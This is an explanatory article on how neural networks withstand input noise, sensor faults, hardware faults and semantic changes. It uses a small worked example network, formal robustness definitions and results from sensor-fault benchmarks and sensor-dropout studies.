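# Robustness of neural networks to sensor noise, hardware faults and semantic changes

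## Feedforward networks, disturbances and three meanings of robustness

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. Trained networks recognise objects in camera images, help drive vehicles and analyse medical scans. A network's robustness is the degree to which its answers stay correct when conditions differ from those of its training and testing. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, take the common definition from the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which define robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, including external interference and harsh environmental conditions. A 2022 draft standard on AI system quality changed "ability" to "degree",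 making robustness a quantity to measure.

Much of the research deals with attackers, who search for a tiny change to an input that fools the network. Networks also fail without an attacker, for example when a thermometer drifts, fog settles on a road, or radiation changes a number in memory. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, searched the literature from January 2012 to July 2021 and found that researchers had studied natural image disturbances far less than attacks, although both reduced performance by similar amounts.

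No test can cover all circumstances, so an engineer has to choose the type and strength of the disturbance and decide whether the network's answer must hold every time, nearly every time or on average. These choices give different definitions of robustness, and a network can do well under one and badly under another.

### What a feedforward network computes

A feedforward network maps an input to an output in one pass through its layers, without loops. Its current output depends only on its current input, whereas a recurrent network also feeds earlier outputs back in (Segee, 1992, *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*). Fully connected networks are feedforward, as are convolutional networks, which slide the same small set of weights across an image. A single pass of a transformer, the design behind current language models, is also feedforward.

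The units of a layer are its neurons. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. In notation close to that of El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, neuron j in layer l computes

y_j(l) = φ( Σ_i w_ji(l) · y_i(l−1) + b_j(l) )

where the y_i(l−1) are the outputs of the layer before, w_ji(l) are the weights, b_j(l) is the bias and φ is the activation function. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

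The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network chooses the class with the highest score. With two classes, the network can instead compare a single score with a threshold. The margin is the difference between the two highest scores or, with a single score, its distance from the threshold. A disturbance changes the answer only if it shifts the scores enough to reduce the margin to zero.

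A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. It has no biases:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(0.5·x1 + x2)

s = 1.5·h1 − 0.5·h2

The network chooses class A if the score s is above 0 and class B otherwise. At the input x = (2, 1), the hidden values are h1 = 1 and h2 = 2, so s = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. The network chooses class A with a margin of 0.5.

Near this input, both ReLUs receive positive sums and pass them on unchanged. Substituting the two hidden values into the score gives s = 1.25·x1 − 2.0·x2. The coefficients form the gradient of the score, g = (1.25, −2.0). A small increase in x1 raises the score by 1.25 times that increase, and a small increase in x2 lowers it by 2.0 times that increase. The formula stops holding where x1 falls to x2 and the first neuron switches off. The line x1 = x2 is 0.71 away from (2, 1), which is fairly far compared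 with the disturbances below.

### Where disturbances enter

A disturbance can enter at the input, in the stored weights, or in an intermediate value, such as h1, sent from one layer to the next. An error at the input passes through every layer. An error in a stored weight affects how the network processes every later input until the memory is rewritten. An error in an intermediate value usually spoils only one answer, unless the circuit that computes the value is broken.

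Noise is a random error that changes from one reading to the next. It often arises in sensors, though analog electronics can also add it to weights and intermediate values. A corruption is anything that degrades the recorded input, including input noise, blur, fog and compression. A sensor fault is a systematic error in a measured signal: an offset, a slow drift, saturation at the top of the range, or a value that sticks. A hardware fault lies in the electronics that store the weights or do the arithmetic. It is transient if it occurs once and leaves no lasting damage, permanent if the defect stays, and intermittent if it comes and goes irregularly. A semantic change alters a meaningful property of the input, such as the lighting, the pose of an object or the wording of a sentence, but should leave the correct answer unchanged.

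The example network shows one case of each. Every row starts from the input (2, 1), with its score of 0.5.

| Disturbance | What happens | New score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The readings come in as (1.9, 1.1) | 0.175 | A |
| Corruption (blur) | Each reading takes on a quarter of its neighbour: (1.75, 1.25) | −0.31 | B |
| Sensor fault (offset) | The second sensor reads 0.3 too high: (2, 1.3) | −0.1 | B |
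| Semantic change (dimmer light) | Both readings halve: (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | A |
| Hardware fault in a weight | The weight 1.5 becomes 0 | −1.0 | B |
| Hardware fault in an intermediate value | h2 arrives as 0 instead of 2 | 1.5 | A |

The dimmer light moves the input much further than the offset does (1.12 against 0.3), but the class stays the same. Because the network has no biases, halving both readings halves every value in it, so the score keeps its sign. No change in overall brightness, however large, can alter this network's answer. The distance between two inputs is therefore a poor predictor of the harm a semantic change will do.

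Drenkow and colleagues trace image disturbances to the stage of recording at which they arise. The environment contributes weather, lighting and objects that block the view. The sensor contributes noise, its own pose and lens distortion. A later rendering step may compress the picture or reduce the number of brightness levels. Blur may therefore come from mist, poor focus or compression. Corruption benchmarks usually imitate all of these in software on clean photographs.

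There is no agreed line between corruption and semantic change. According to Wang and colleagues, the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 classifies robustness to rotation and translation as a type of corruption robustness, while other researchers class rotation, scaling, cropping and tilting as semantic perturbations. A workable test is whether the data accurately record the scene. By this test, the tilt in a sharp photograph of a tilted road sign is a semantic change, because the photograph shows the sign as it is, while the blur in a photograph of an upright sign is corruption. Whether the correct label survives the change is a separate and sometimes difficult question, since a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

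A harsh environment is a set of operating conditions, such as radiation, heat, vibration, dust or low supply voltage, that disturbs sensors or electronics. It is a cause of disturbances rather than another kind of disturbance, and one condition can produce several kinds at once. Heat, for example, can make a sensor noisier and also shift the timing of the chip that runs the network. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine a satellite carrying a chip with 150 physical neurons, of which solar radiation may destroy 50 over ten years. There are about 2 × 10^40 ways to lose 50 neurons out of 150, too many to test them all.

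A disturbance does not always lead to a wrong answer. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong part of the system's internal state, and a failure is a wrong result delivered to the user. If a particle strikes the memory of the example network and changes the weight 1.5 to 0, the strike is the fault and the wrong weight is the error. For the input (2, 1), the network now returns class B, which is a failure. For (1, 2), however, h1 is already 0, so the damaged weight is multiplied by zero and the score is −1.25 with or without the damage. The error stays in memory but has no effect on the score until an input makes h1 positive. It can then cause a wrong result without a crash or a warning. Such a hardware error is usually called silent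 data corruption.

### Three definitions of robustness

Write f(x) for the class that the network chooses at input x, and δ for a disturbance added to that input.

**Worst-case robustness** at x means that no disturbance in a stated set Δ changes the answer:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in Δ

The set is often all disturbances up to some size ε. Wang and colleagues call this property local robustness, because it concerns the neighbourhood of one input. They call the smallest size at which it fails pointwise robustness. A certificate is a proof that the property holds. Pointwise robustness depends on how one measures the size of a disturbance. If ε limits the straight-line length of the disturbance, the example network at (2, 1) is robust up to ε = 0.212. If ε limits the change in each reading separately, the worst case lowers x1 and raises x2 by ε each. The score then drops by 3.25·ε and reaches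 zero at ε = 0.154.

**Average-case robustness** is the expected accuracy over a distribution of inputs and disturbances:

A = E_(x, y) E_δ [ 1 if f(x + δ) = y, otherwise 0 ]

Here y is the correct label and E stands for the expected value. Most robustness benchmarks estimate this quantity by disturbing test inputs and counting correct answers.

**Probabilistic robustness** at x means that the chance of a changed answer stays below a stated bound η:

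P_δ [ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ η

The last two meanings differ in whether they average over inputs. If a network classifies ten undisturbed inputs correctly and noise changes each answer with a probability of 8%, average accuracy under noise is 92%. It is also 92% if nine of the answers never change and the tenth changes 80% of the time. With a bound of 10%, all ten inputs pass the probabilistic test in the first case, but one fails badly in the second. If that input shows the only pedestrian in the set, average accuracy is the wrong measure to use because it hides this failure.

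Rare conditions raise the same problem on a larger scale. If fog appears in 1% of the images and a network fails on every foggy one, its accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Drenkow and colleagues criticize expected loss, the usual measure of performance in machine learning, for this reason. They propose making the rare condition artificially common in the test while the rest of the scene varies as before. They also distinguish rare events in the same environment, such as snow in Florida, from a change of environment, such as road signs from another country.

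Accuracy also compares the disturbed answer with the correct label, while the worst-case and probabilistic conditions, as written above, compare it with the undisturbed answer. Under those conditions, a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer to an input under every disturbance counts as perfectly robust for that input. A robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on undisturbed data.

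None of this extends easily from one input to all inputs. Wherever a network separates two classes, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so even a tiny disturbance can change their label. Wang and colleagues describe how Leino and colleagues avoid this problem by adding an output for "no prediction". The network counts as globally robust if no two inputs within a given distance of each other receive different ordinary labels, so it must output "no prediction" in a strip along every boundary. Other researchers limit changes in the network's scores rather than its labels, and the field has not agreed on one definition.

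### How input noise reaches the score

For small random errors there is a simple rule. Add a disturbance δ = (δ1, …, δd) to the d inputs. As long as the disturbance is small, the score changes almost in proportion to it:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g1·δ1 + … + gd·δd

where the g's are the components of the gradient at x. Let the errors be independent, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ. The mean of the score then stays at s(x). The variances of independent terms add up, and multiplying an error by g_i multiplies its variance by g_i², so

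variance of s = σ²·(g1² + … + gd²)

standard deviation of s = σ·‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The first step is a Taylor expansion cut off after its linear term, a method that *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) lists among the earlier tools for studying fault tolerance.

For Gaussian noise, the rule also gives the chance that the answer changes. With margin m, this chance is Φ(−m / (σ·‖g‖)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A larger margin lowers the chance and a longer gradient raises it, so both are needed to judge how robust the answer is.

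The standard deviation of the score depends strongly on whether the sensor errors are independent. In the example network, it is 2.36·σ if they are. If both sensors share one source of noise, so that their errors are always equal, the errors partly cancel in the score and its standard deviation is only 0.75·σ. If the errors are always opposite, they reinforce each other and the standard deviation is 3.25·σ.

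The rule also fails when noise switches neurons on and off. At the input (1, 1.1), the first neuron of the example network is just off, so it contributes nothing to the local gradient, which is (−0.25, −0.5). For noise with σ = 0.5, the rule predicts a standard deviation of 0.28 in the score. But this noise switches the neuron on in about 44% of draws, and the actual standard deviation is about 0.70.

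### The worst disturbance and a typical one

At (2, 1) the rule is almost exact for moderate noise, so we can cleanly compare the worst disturbance of a given length with a random one. Moving directly against the gradient lowers the score fastest. The gradient's length is √(1.25² + 2.0²) = 2.36, so the margin of 0.5 falls to zero after a distance of 0.5 / 2.36 = 0.212. The nearest input on the decision boundary is (1.888, 1.180).

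Independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15 on each reading has a root-mean-square length of 0.15·√2 = 0.212, the same as the distance to the boundary. The score then has a standard deviation of 0.15 × 2.36 = 0.354, so the threshold is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean and the answer changes in about 8% of draws.

The low figure reflects the direction of the draws as well as their length. About 37% of the draws are longer than 0.212, which is enough to cross the boundary in the right direction, but most of these point in directions that don't cross it. A disturbance of exactly 0.212 reaches the boundary in only one direction, and one twice as long crosses it in a third of all directions.

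The network is not worst-case robust at this input for disturbances of length up to 0.25. If class A is correct, its expected accuracy at this input under the noise is 92%. It satisfies probabilistic robustness with a bound of 10% but not 5%. To meet the 5% bound, σ would have to fall to 0.129, and to meet a 1% bound, to 0.091.

The gap widens quickly as the number of inputs grows. Noise on d inputs has a typical length of σ·√d, but only the part along the gradient changes the score, and that part has a standard deviation of σ. If the typical length equals the distance to the boundary, the threshold lies √d standard deviations from the mean. For two inputs, that gives the 8% above. For a hundred inputs, the threshold is ten standard deviations away, and in practice the noise never reaches it. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so random noise would have to be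 about 39 times as long as the shortest harmful disturbance to change 8% of the answers. This calculation assumes that the score is linear over the whole distance. Real networks are not linear, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its exact size. It still explains why a network can pass a demanding noise test even though a very small disturbance can make it give a wrong answer.

The worst case matters for sensor faults as well as attacks, because the direction of a fault is not random. An offset of 0.25 on the second reading alone reduces the margin to zero, and it is only slightly larger than the shortest harmful disturbance, 0.212. Disturbances also combine. The dimmer light in the table left the answer unchanged but cut the margin to 0.25, so the same noise with σ = 0.15 now changes the answer in 24% of draws instead of 8%. Testing either disturbance alone would miss this increase.

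### Robust to bad data, or to bad hardware

So far "robustness" has covered both bad inputs and damaged weights, but the older literature on fault tolerance distinguishes the two. In *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) say that fault tolerance is commonly confused with robustness to noisy inputs. In their usage, a robust system copes with errors in its data, while a fault-tolerant one keeps performing to specification when connections break, weights are wrong or neurons give inaccurate outputs. They credit Nijhuis with plainer names for these two properties, data fault tolerance and hardware fault tolerance. Research on hardware fault tolerance has since become a field of its own. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), in its revised version, covers 220 articles published between January 2019 and March 2024.

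Other sources distinguish robustness from fault tolerance differently. Avizienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which originate outside the system. By this definition, a network that survives cosmic rays is robust. For Kulakov and colleagues, the same network is fault-tolerant, because the damage appears in a weight or a neuron. For calculations, the place where a fault acts is more useful than its origin, because it determines which numbers change. Disturbing a weight changes the function the network computes, while disturbing an input does not.

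The older literature also separates fault tolerance from graceful degradation. Kulakov and colleagues define fault tolerance as guaranteed proper operation despite failed components. Graceful degradation is a weaker property that allows performance to fall as faults grow more severe, but only in a controlled way. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) expresses the difference through the permitted deviation ε, which is 0 for complete fault tolerance and above 0 for graceful degradation.

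That number bounds the loss from a given set of faults but doesn't describe how performance changes as faults accumulate. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) centres its definition on that change, requiring performance to decrease gradually with the number of failures, without abrupt collapse. A system can have bounded loss without gradual decline, and vice versa. If five copies of the example network decide by majority vote, the result at (2, 1) is perfect with one or two broken copies but may be wrong with three, so performance can collapse at the third fault. If the system averages the five scores instead, each copy that fails and contributes zero reduces the margin by 0.1, which is graceful degradation.

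What counts as a loss depends on what the user needs. If h2 fails and sends 0, the score rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The class stays the same, so for a user who needs only the class, the network has tolerated the fault completely. But if the user needs the score itself, for example as the voltage for a motor, it is now three times what it should be.

The worst case and the average can differ as much for faults as for noise. The example network has six weights. Setting a single weight to zero, a standard way to simulate a broken connection, changes the class at (2, 1) for two of the six weights. Segee warns that adding parameters that do nothing improves such an average without improving the network. With six useless weights added, only two of twelve faults are harmful, but the most damaging one still takes the score to −1.0.

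El Mhamdi and colleagues make the same distinction for crashed neurons, which send 0 to the next layer. Their expected robustness averages the output error over all sets of a given number of failed neurons. In the example network at (2, 1), the average error with one failure is 1.25. For the worst case, they give a bound that requires no fault testing. With one hidden layer, the bound is the number of crashed neurons times the largest neuron output times the largest outgoing weight. Here it is 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.0, while the largest actual error is 1.5. The bound is safe but pessimistic because it multiplies the largest output by the largest weight, which belong to different neurons in this network.

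Researchers have long disagreed about whether trained networks degrade gracefully on their own. Those who think they do point to the brain, which loses cells all the time without obvious harm. Segee tested the claim on networks with 100 hidden neurons that had learned to reproduce a sine curve from thirty points. All three training methods he tried produced critical weights, and losing just one of them could ruin the curve. However, Emmerson and Damper (1993), in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, observed some graceful degradation when they damaged networks for pattern recognition. The task may explain part of the difference, since a classifier still picks the same class when the error in its output is smaller than the margin, while any output error changes a fitted curve.

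The NeuroComp paper states as a theorem that networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, degrade gracefully, but its own test network has only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Kulakov and colleagues are more cautious and point out that a network may withstand a limited number of faults and then lose its performance abruptly. Spare neurons are necessary because, as El Mhamdi and colleagues argue, a network built with the minimum number of neurons for its task cannot tolerate the loss of any. They are not sufficient, however, because Segee found that a network may depend mostly on a few neurons, and that two others may contribute large opposite values that cancel until one of them fails.

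## Noisy and failing sensors

Many neural networks take in sensor measurements such as temperatures, pressures, currents or accelerations, either as single numbers or as series over time. The sensors often work in harsh environments. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017) gives the example of water monitoring, where water currents, debris and bad weather make faults more likely, and a bad reading can trigger a false flood warning or hide a real flood.

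### Fault types and their formulas

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for ten sensor faults as part of a benchmark called MuViS-C. The benchmark tests virtual sensors, which are models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as the charge left in a battery, from other measurements. The faults come from older catalogues of how physical sensors fail, including the one by Jesus and colleagues.

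In the formulas, x_t is the reading at step t of a window of T readings, counted from 0 to T − 1. The severity s runs from 0 to 1. Brandt and colleagues first standardise every channel, so 0 is its mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The constant k is 3, so the largest offset is three standard deviations.

| Fault | What the reading x_t becomes |
|---|---|
| Offset | x_t + s·k |
| Noise | x_t + ε_t, where ε_t is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s·k |
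| Scaling | x_t · (1 + s·(k − 1)) |
| Growing scaling | x_t · (1 + s·(k − 1)·t/(T − 1)) |
| Linear drift | x_t + s·k·t/(T − 1) |
| Accelerating drift | x_t + s·k·(t/(T − 1))² |
| Outliers | with probability 0.3·s, x_t + δ_t, where δ_t is uniform between −k and k; otherwise x_t |
| Hard saturation | x_t, cut off at ±h, where h = (1 − s)·k |
| Soft saturation | x_t within ±h; beyond that, only 40% of the excess remains |
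| Stuck value | s·k, whatever the true reading |

Averaging reduces independent noise but does not remove a shared offset. If 25 readings each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.08, but if all 25 are 0.4 too high, the average is also 0.4 too high. A drifting or stuck sensor may not look faulty, because drift can resemble a real trend and a stuck value can lie well inside the normal range.

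Different types of fault at the same severity do not degrade the data equally. At s = 0.5, an offset moves every reading by 1.5 standard deviations, while hard saturation affects only the readings more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, about 13% if the channel is normally distributed. A stuck value removes all information from its channel even at the lowest severity.

### One faulty sensor in the example network

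At the input (2, 1), an offset of −0.4 on x1 makes the first reading 1.6. The hidden values become h1 = 0.6 and h2 = 1.8, and the score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which leaves no margin. The gradient gives the same result, since 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, the full margin. If the offset grows by 0.1 a day, the network fails at this input after four days.

An offset of +0.4 on x1 would raise the score to 1.0 and do no harm, but a downward offset of the same size would remove the margin. The offsets and drifts in MuViS-C only push readings up, and its scaling faults only amplify them, so a test of that kind would miss the weakness to offsets on x1 at this input.

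Scaling x1 by 0.8 also gives 1.6 and a score of 0, but scaling and offset faults have different effects at larger readings. At (20, 10), the score without a fault is 5. The offset of −0.4 lowers it to 4.5, which is harmless, while the scaling fault lowers it to 0 again.

A sensor that fails completely may read 0. If x1 reads 0 at (2, 1), h1 falls to 0, h2 falls to 1 and the score is −0.5, so the network changes its answer to B. If x2 reads 0 instead, h1 and h2 become 2 and 1, the score rises to 2.5 and the answer stays A. The network still needs x2, because with x2 at 0 the score is 1.25·x1 and the network chooses A for every positive x1, whether or not A is right. At (1, 2), where the intact network chooses B, losing x2 changes the answer to A, while losing x1 leaves it at B.

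### Ten faults on nine datasets

MuViS-C repeats this kind of test on trained models. Two of its nine datasets cover air pollution in Beijing, and three cover the sideways speed of racing cars. The other four cover heart rate from a wristband, battery charge, tyre temperature and a simulated chemical plant. The inputs have between 6 and 33 channels. Brandt and colleagues apply every fault to every channel, one channel at a time, at 20 severities from 0.05 to 1. This makes 1,200 tests per model for heart rate and 6,600 for the chemical plant.

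For each test they compute the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between estimate and true value. Three measures summarise the results:

mPC = average RMSE over all faults, channels and severities

rPC = mPC / RMSE on clean data

s_cross = lowest severity at which any fault on any channel makes the RMSE at least as large as that of always predicting the training mean

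The first measure gives the error a user would see, in the units of the target. The ratio rPC gives the loss relative to the model's own clean performance, so 1 means no loss. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann and Boschmann, 2025) earlier proposed a standardised robustness score for forecasting models, and rPC is essentially the reciprocal of that score. The crossing severity s_cross is based on the single worst combination.

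The next table compares the six models that received no robustness training. For the two error columns, Brandt and colleagues divide each model's error on a dataset by the error of the best of all nine models they tested on it, then take the geometric mean over datasets.

| Model | Clean error (1 = best) | Error under faults (1 = best) | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
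| CatBoost (decision trees) | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent network) | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| TST (transformer) | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional network) | 1.03 | 1.40 | 2.11 |
| PatchTSMixer (fully connected layers) | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.40 |

The two tree models, which are not neural networks, had the best average ranks for error under faults without any special training. They ranked 2.3 and 2.6 out of nine, slightly ahead of xLSTM-Mixer at 3.0. Each tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which choose an output by comparing readings with thresholds. The tree models probably did well because a reading beyond a tree's last threshold can move further without effect, whereas the output of a ReLU network can keep growing. Brandt and colleagues credit the design of tree models in general and do not test this explanation.

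ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data but lost the most accuracy under faults, with an average error 2.1 times its clean error. Much of this increase came from two datasets, battery charge and tyre temperature, where its error grew 9.2-fold and 4.8-fold. On the other seven, its error averaged about 1.5 times its clean error.

A model whose error grows by a larger factor when sensors fail can still be the more accurate one. On heart rate, faulty sensors raised ModernTCN's error from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, a ratio of 2.2. XGBoost's ratio was only 1.3, but its error rose from 9.5 to 12.4, so ModernTCN with a broken sensor was more accurate on average than XGBoost with all sensors working. On tyre temperature, XGBoost was more accurate when sensors failed. Its error rose from 3.7 to 4.4, while ModernTCN's rose from 2.4 to 11.4, which is worse than predicting the mean.

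The ratio also depends on how much a model has learned from its sensors. If it has learned little, a sensor failure adds little to its error. ModernTCN's clean error is about 27 times smaller than the error from predicting the mean on the battery data, but only about 1.2 times smaller on the chemical plant data, where nearly every model stayed within a few per cent of its clean error.

Every model did worse than predicting the mean under at least one fault on at least one dataset. On tyre temperature, all six models in the table reached that point at a severity (s_cross) of 0.10 or lower. A low severity can still be a large disturbance, since a stuck value at severity 0.05 already amounts to a dead sensor. A low s_cross may therefore mean only that the model cannot predict well without one of its channels. The differences in s_cross between models were not statistically significant (p = 0.187).

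The average rPC for each fault type ranged from 1.07 for soft saturation to 1.92 for stuck values. Offsets (1.81) did more harm than noise (1.55), as expected if the models average over the window.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) tests forecasting models when several sensors fail together. Most of its eight fault scenarios disturb up to half of the eligible channels, and the faults include shifted timing and gaps in the data. Ranking models by clean error could again give a different order from ranking them by error under the worst fault. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model used without further training, had the largest loss on two of the four datasets. Windmann and Brandt worked on both benchmarks, so this is not a fully independent check.

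### What training for robustness gains and costs

Brandt and colleagues also trained the TST transformer in three ways meant to make it robust. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small disturbance of each training input and trains on the result. Sensor dropout sets whole channels to zero at random. F2F first trains the network to reconstruct channels damaged by simulated faults, then fits only the output layer to the task.

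The changes below are relative to the ordinary TST, averaged over the nine datasets and worked out from the published averages.

| Training | Clean error | Error under faults | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 1.72 |
| Adversarial | +33% | −3% | 1.25 |
| Sensor dropout | +27% | +10% | 1.48 |
| F2F | +20% | −11% | 1.27 |

All three methods improve rPC, the ratio of error under faults to clean error, but they also raise the clean error, which in itself lowers the ratio. Adversarial training has the best ratio but leaves the error under faults almost unchanged, and sensor dropout increases that error. On heart rate, adversarial training raised the clean error from 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute and the error under faults from 12.5 to 15.4, yet rPC fell from 1.82 to 1.18. Choosing a network by rPC alone would therefore favor the one with the higher error in both conditions.

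Some methods did better on particular datasets than they did on average. On tyre temperature, adversarial training cut the error under faults from 8.2 to 4.6 and slightly lowered the error on clean data. F2F halved the battery error under faults, but on heart rate its average error was worse than that of predicting the mean. These results come from one training run per model and dataset. The comparison also slightly favours F2F, which trains on simulated offsets and noise, and adversarial training, which Brandt and colleagues tuned using the same two faults.

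The best method depends on the fault. In the forecasting benchmark, adversarial training and training with random noise worked best on data where wrong values harmed the forecasts most. Training on simulated faults worked best on road-traffic data, where missing and frozen readings were the most harmful.

### Sensor dropout and fault detection

Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2024), in *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*, introduced the form of sensor dropout that Brandt and colleagues use. During training, each sensor's readings are multiplied by a random mask:

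x̃_c = m_c · x_c, where m_c is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

A small calculation shows what this does. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity u, and a linear model estimates it as w1·x1 + w2·x2. Without dropout, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Training may end at (1, 0), and the model then fails completely when the first sensor dies. With dropout, the expected squared error is

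u² · [ p·(1 − p)·(w1² + w2²) + ((1 − p)·(w1 + w2) − 1)² ]

The first term penalises unequal weights, so the best solution is w1 = w2 = 1/(2 − p). For p = 0.2, both weights are 0.56. If one sensor fails, the estimate is 44% too low, whereas with weights (1, 0) it would be zero if the first sensor failed. If the sensors' noise is independent, the equal weights also reduce the noise in the estimate from σ with weights (1, 0) to 0.79σ.

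When both sensors work, the estimate is 1.11·u, or 11% too high, because the weights are a compromise between having one sensor and having two. A model given information about which sensors work could avoid this compromise by using a weight of 0.5 for each sensor when both work and 1 for the working sensor when one fails.

Mena and colleagues found that sensor dropout greatly reduced accuracy when all sensors were available. On air pollution data from five Chinese cities, their ordinary model explained 92% of the variance, and the model trained with sensor dropout only 53%. They suspect that the complete set of sensors appears too rarely in training. Brandt and colleagues used a version of the method that picks at random from all possible sets of working channels. The complete set comes up once in 63 draws with six channels but once in 8.6 billion with 33, so a 33-channel network almost never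 trains on the condition in which it will mostly work.

Sensor dropout works much better with a fault detector. Once the detector identifies the bad channel, the system can replace its readings with the training mean, which is 0 on the standardised scale and exactly the input that sensor dropout uses in training. With this replacement, Brandt and colleagues found an average rPC of 1.03 for the network with sensor dropout, against 1.72 for the ordinary TST, and its actual error was 24% lower. Without a detector, the network receives readings from an offset channel as if they were normal, and dropout has not trained it to handle wrong values.

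Replacing a lost input with its mean is not enough if the network has not been trained for it. In the example network at (2, 1), replacing a lost x1 with its mean preserves the answer only if that mean is above 1.6.

The detector result assumes that the detector finds every fault. Jesus and colleagues describe three ways to build one. A detector can apply fixed rules such as a permitted range, compare each reading with a forecast from past or neighbouring readings, or use a model that learns what normal and faulty data look like. A range check catches a reading of −80 °C but misses a thermometer stuck at 15 °C. False alarms matter less, because replacing a healthy channel raises the dropout network's error by only about 3% on average.

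Even with a perfect detector, the network with dropout has a higher error when all sensors work. On heart rate, its error is 12.1 with all sensors and 13.2 with one replaced, while the ordinary TST has errors of 6.9 and 15.1. Dropout therefore lowers the time-weighted average error only if a sensor is missing at least 73% of the time. For tyre temperature, the threshold is 16%. A system with a detector could also keep both networks and switch to the one with dropout when it detects a fault.

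The system can also tell the network which values are missing. *MEOX* (Albughdadi, 2026) applied this to satellite images. Marking blanked patches as missing, instead of leaving them as zeros, raised the overlap score between predicted and true land-cover maps from 19.4% to 26.5%.

Real sensors often share parts, so their faults are not independent. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) describes a surgical force sensor with eight channels on four optical fibres, so one broken fibre removes two channels at once. The model's training therefore includes dropping channels in those pairs. MuViS-C includes only one faulty channel at a time, so it does not cover this case.

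### Lost channels and noisy channels

Sensor dropout prepares a network for missing channels. Kurosawa (2026) asked whether it also helps against noise in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*. The dataset contains 28,462 windows from earthquake recordings, vibrations recorded by an optical fibre in a borehole, and vibrations of industrial machines. Each window is reduced to eight channels of 256 samples, and the task is to decide whether it contains an event.

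Kurosawa compared three standard networks with his own design, CEPHALON, which processes the signal in eight parallel branches and averages three output units. He trained all four with sensor dropout at p = 0.2, then removed channels or added noise to all of them. At a noise level of −2.5 dB, the noise has 1.8 times the power of the signal, and at −5 dB it has 3.2 times. The scores are AUC values, the probability that a random window with an event scores higher than a random window without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

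| Detector | Clean | 4 of 8 channels lost | 7 of 8 lost | Noise, −2.5 dB | Noise, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.939 | 0.899 |
| Convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.572 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.532 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.805 | 0.698 |
| CEPHALON without sensor dropout | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 | not reported | 0.603 |

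A network's tolerance of noise was a poor guide to its tolerance of lost channels. The temporal convolutional network handled lost channels best and noise worst. CEPHALON handled noise best but, with only one channel left, did worst of the four dropout-trained networks.

Dropout did not measurably reduce performance on clean data here, unlike in the studies by Mena and Brandt. One likely reason is that the dropout was lighter. With p = 0.2 and eight channels, about 17% of training windows keep all their channels. The clean task is also so easy that a small drop in performance would not show.

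Kurosawa claims that CEPHALON tolerates noise mainly because of sensor dropout, and that its parallel branches matter little. Training without dropout lowered its AUC at −5 dB from 0.899 to 0.603, whereas leaving only one branch and one output unit switched on lowered it to 0.853.

The other rows of the table do not fit this claim well. The convolutional networks had the same dropout and still fell almost to chance, so dropout alone does not produce tolerance of noise. At −5 dB, removing dropout from CEPHALON lowers the score by 0.30, while replacing CEPHALON with the plain convolutional network lowers it by 0.39. Kurosawa acknowledges that the convolutional results point to an interaction between dropout and the rest of the design, but he still calls dropout the dominant cause.

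Kurosawa's experiments lack several comparisons needed to settle the matter. He doesn't report how a standard network without dropout performs under noise, so we can't tell whether dropout helped the standard networks at all. He switched off the extra branches only after the network had been trained with random subsets of them. A fair test would train a single-branch version from the start. He did not remove the shared first stage, which selects among several sub-networks and learns how the channels relate to each other. CEPHALON also had a training objective that the other networks lacked. The three repetitions varied the noise but not the training, so the results don't show how much training runs of the same design would differ.

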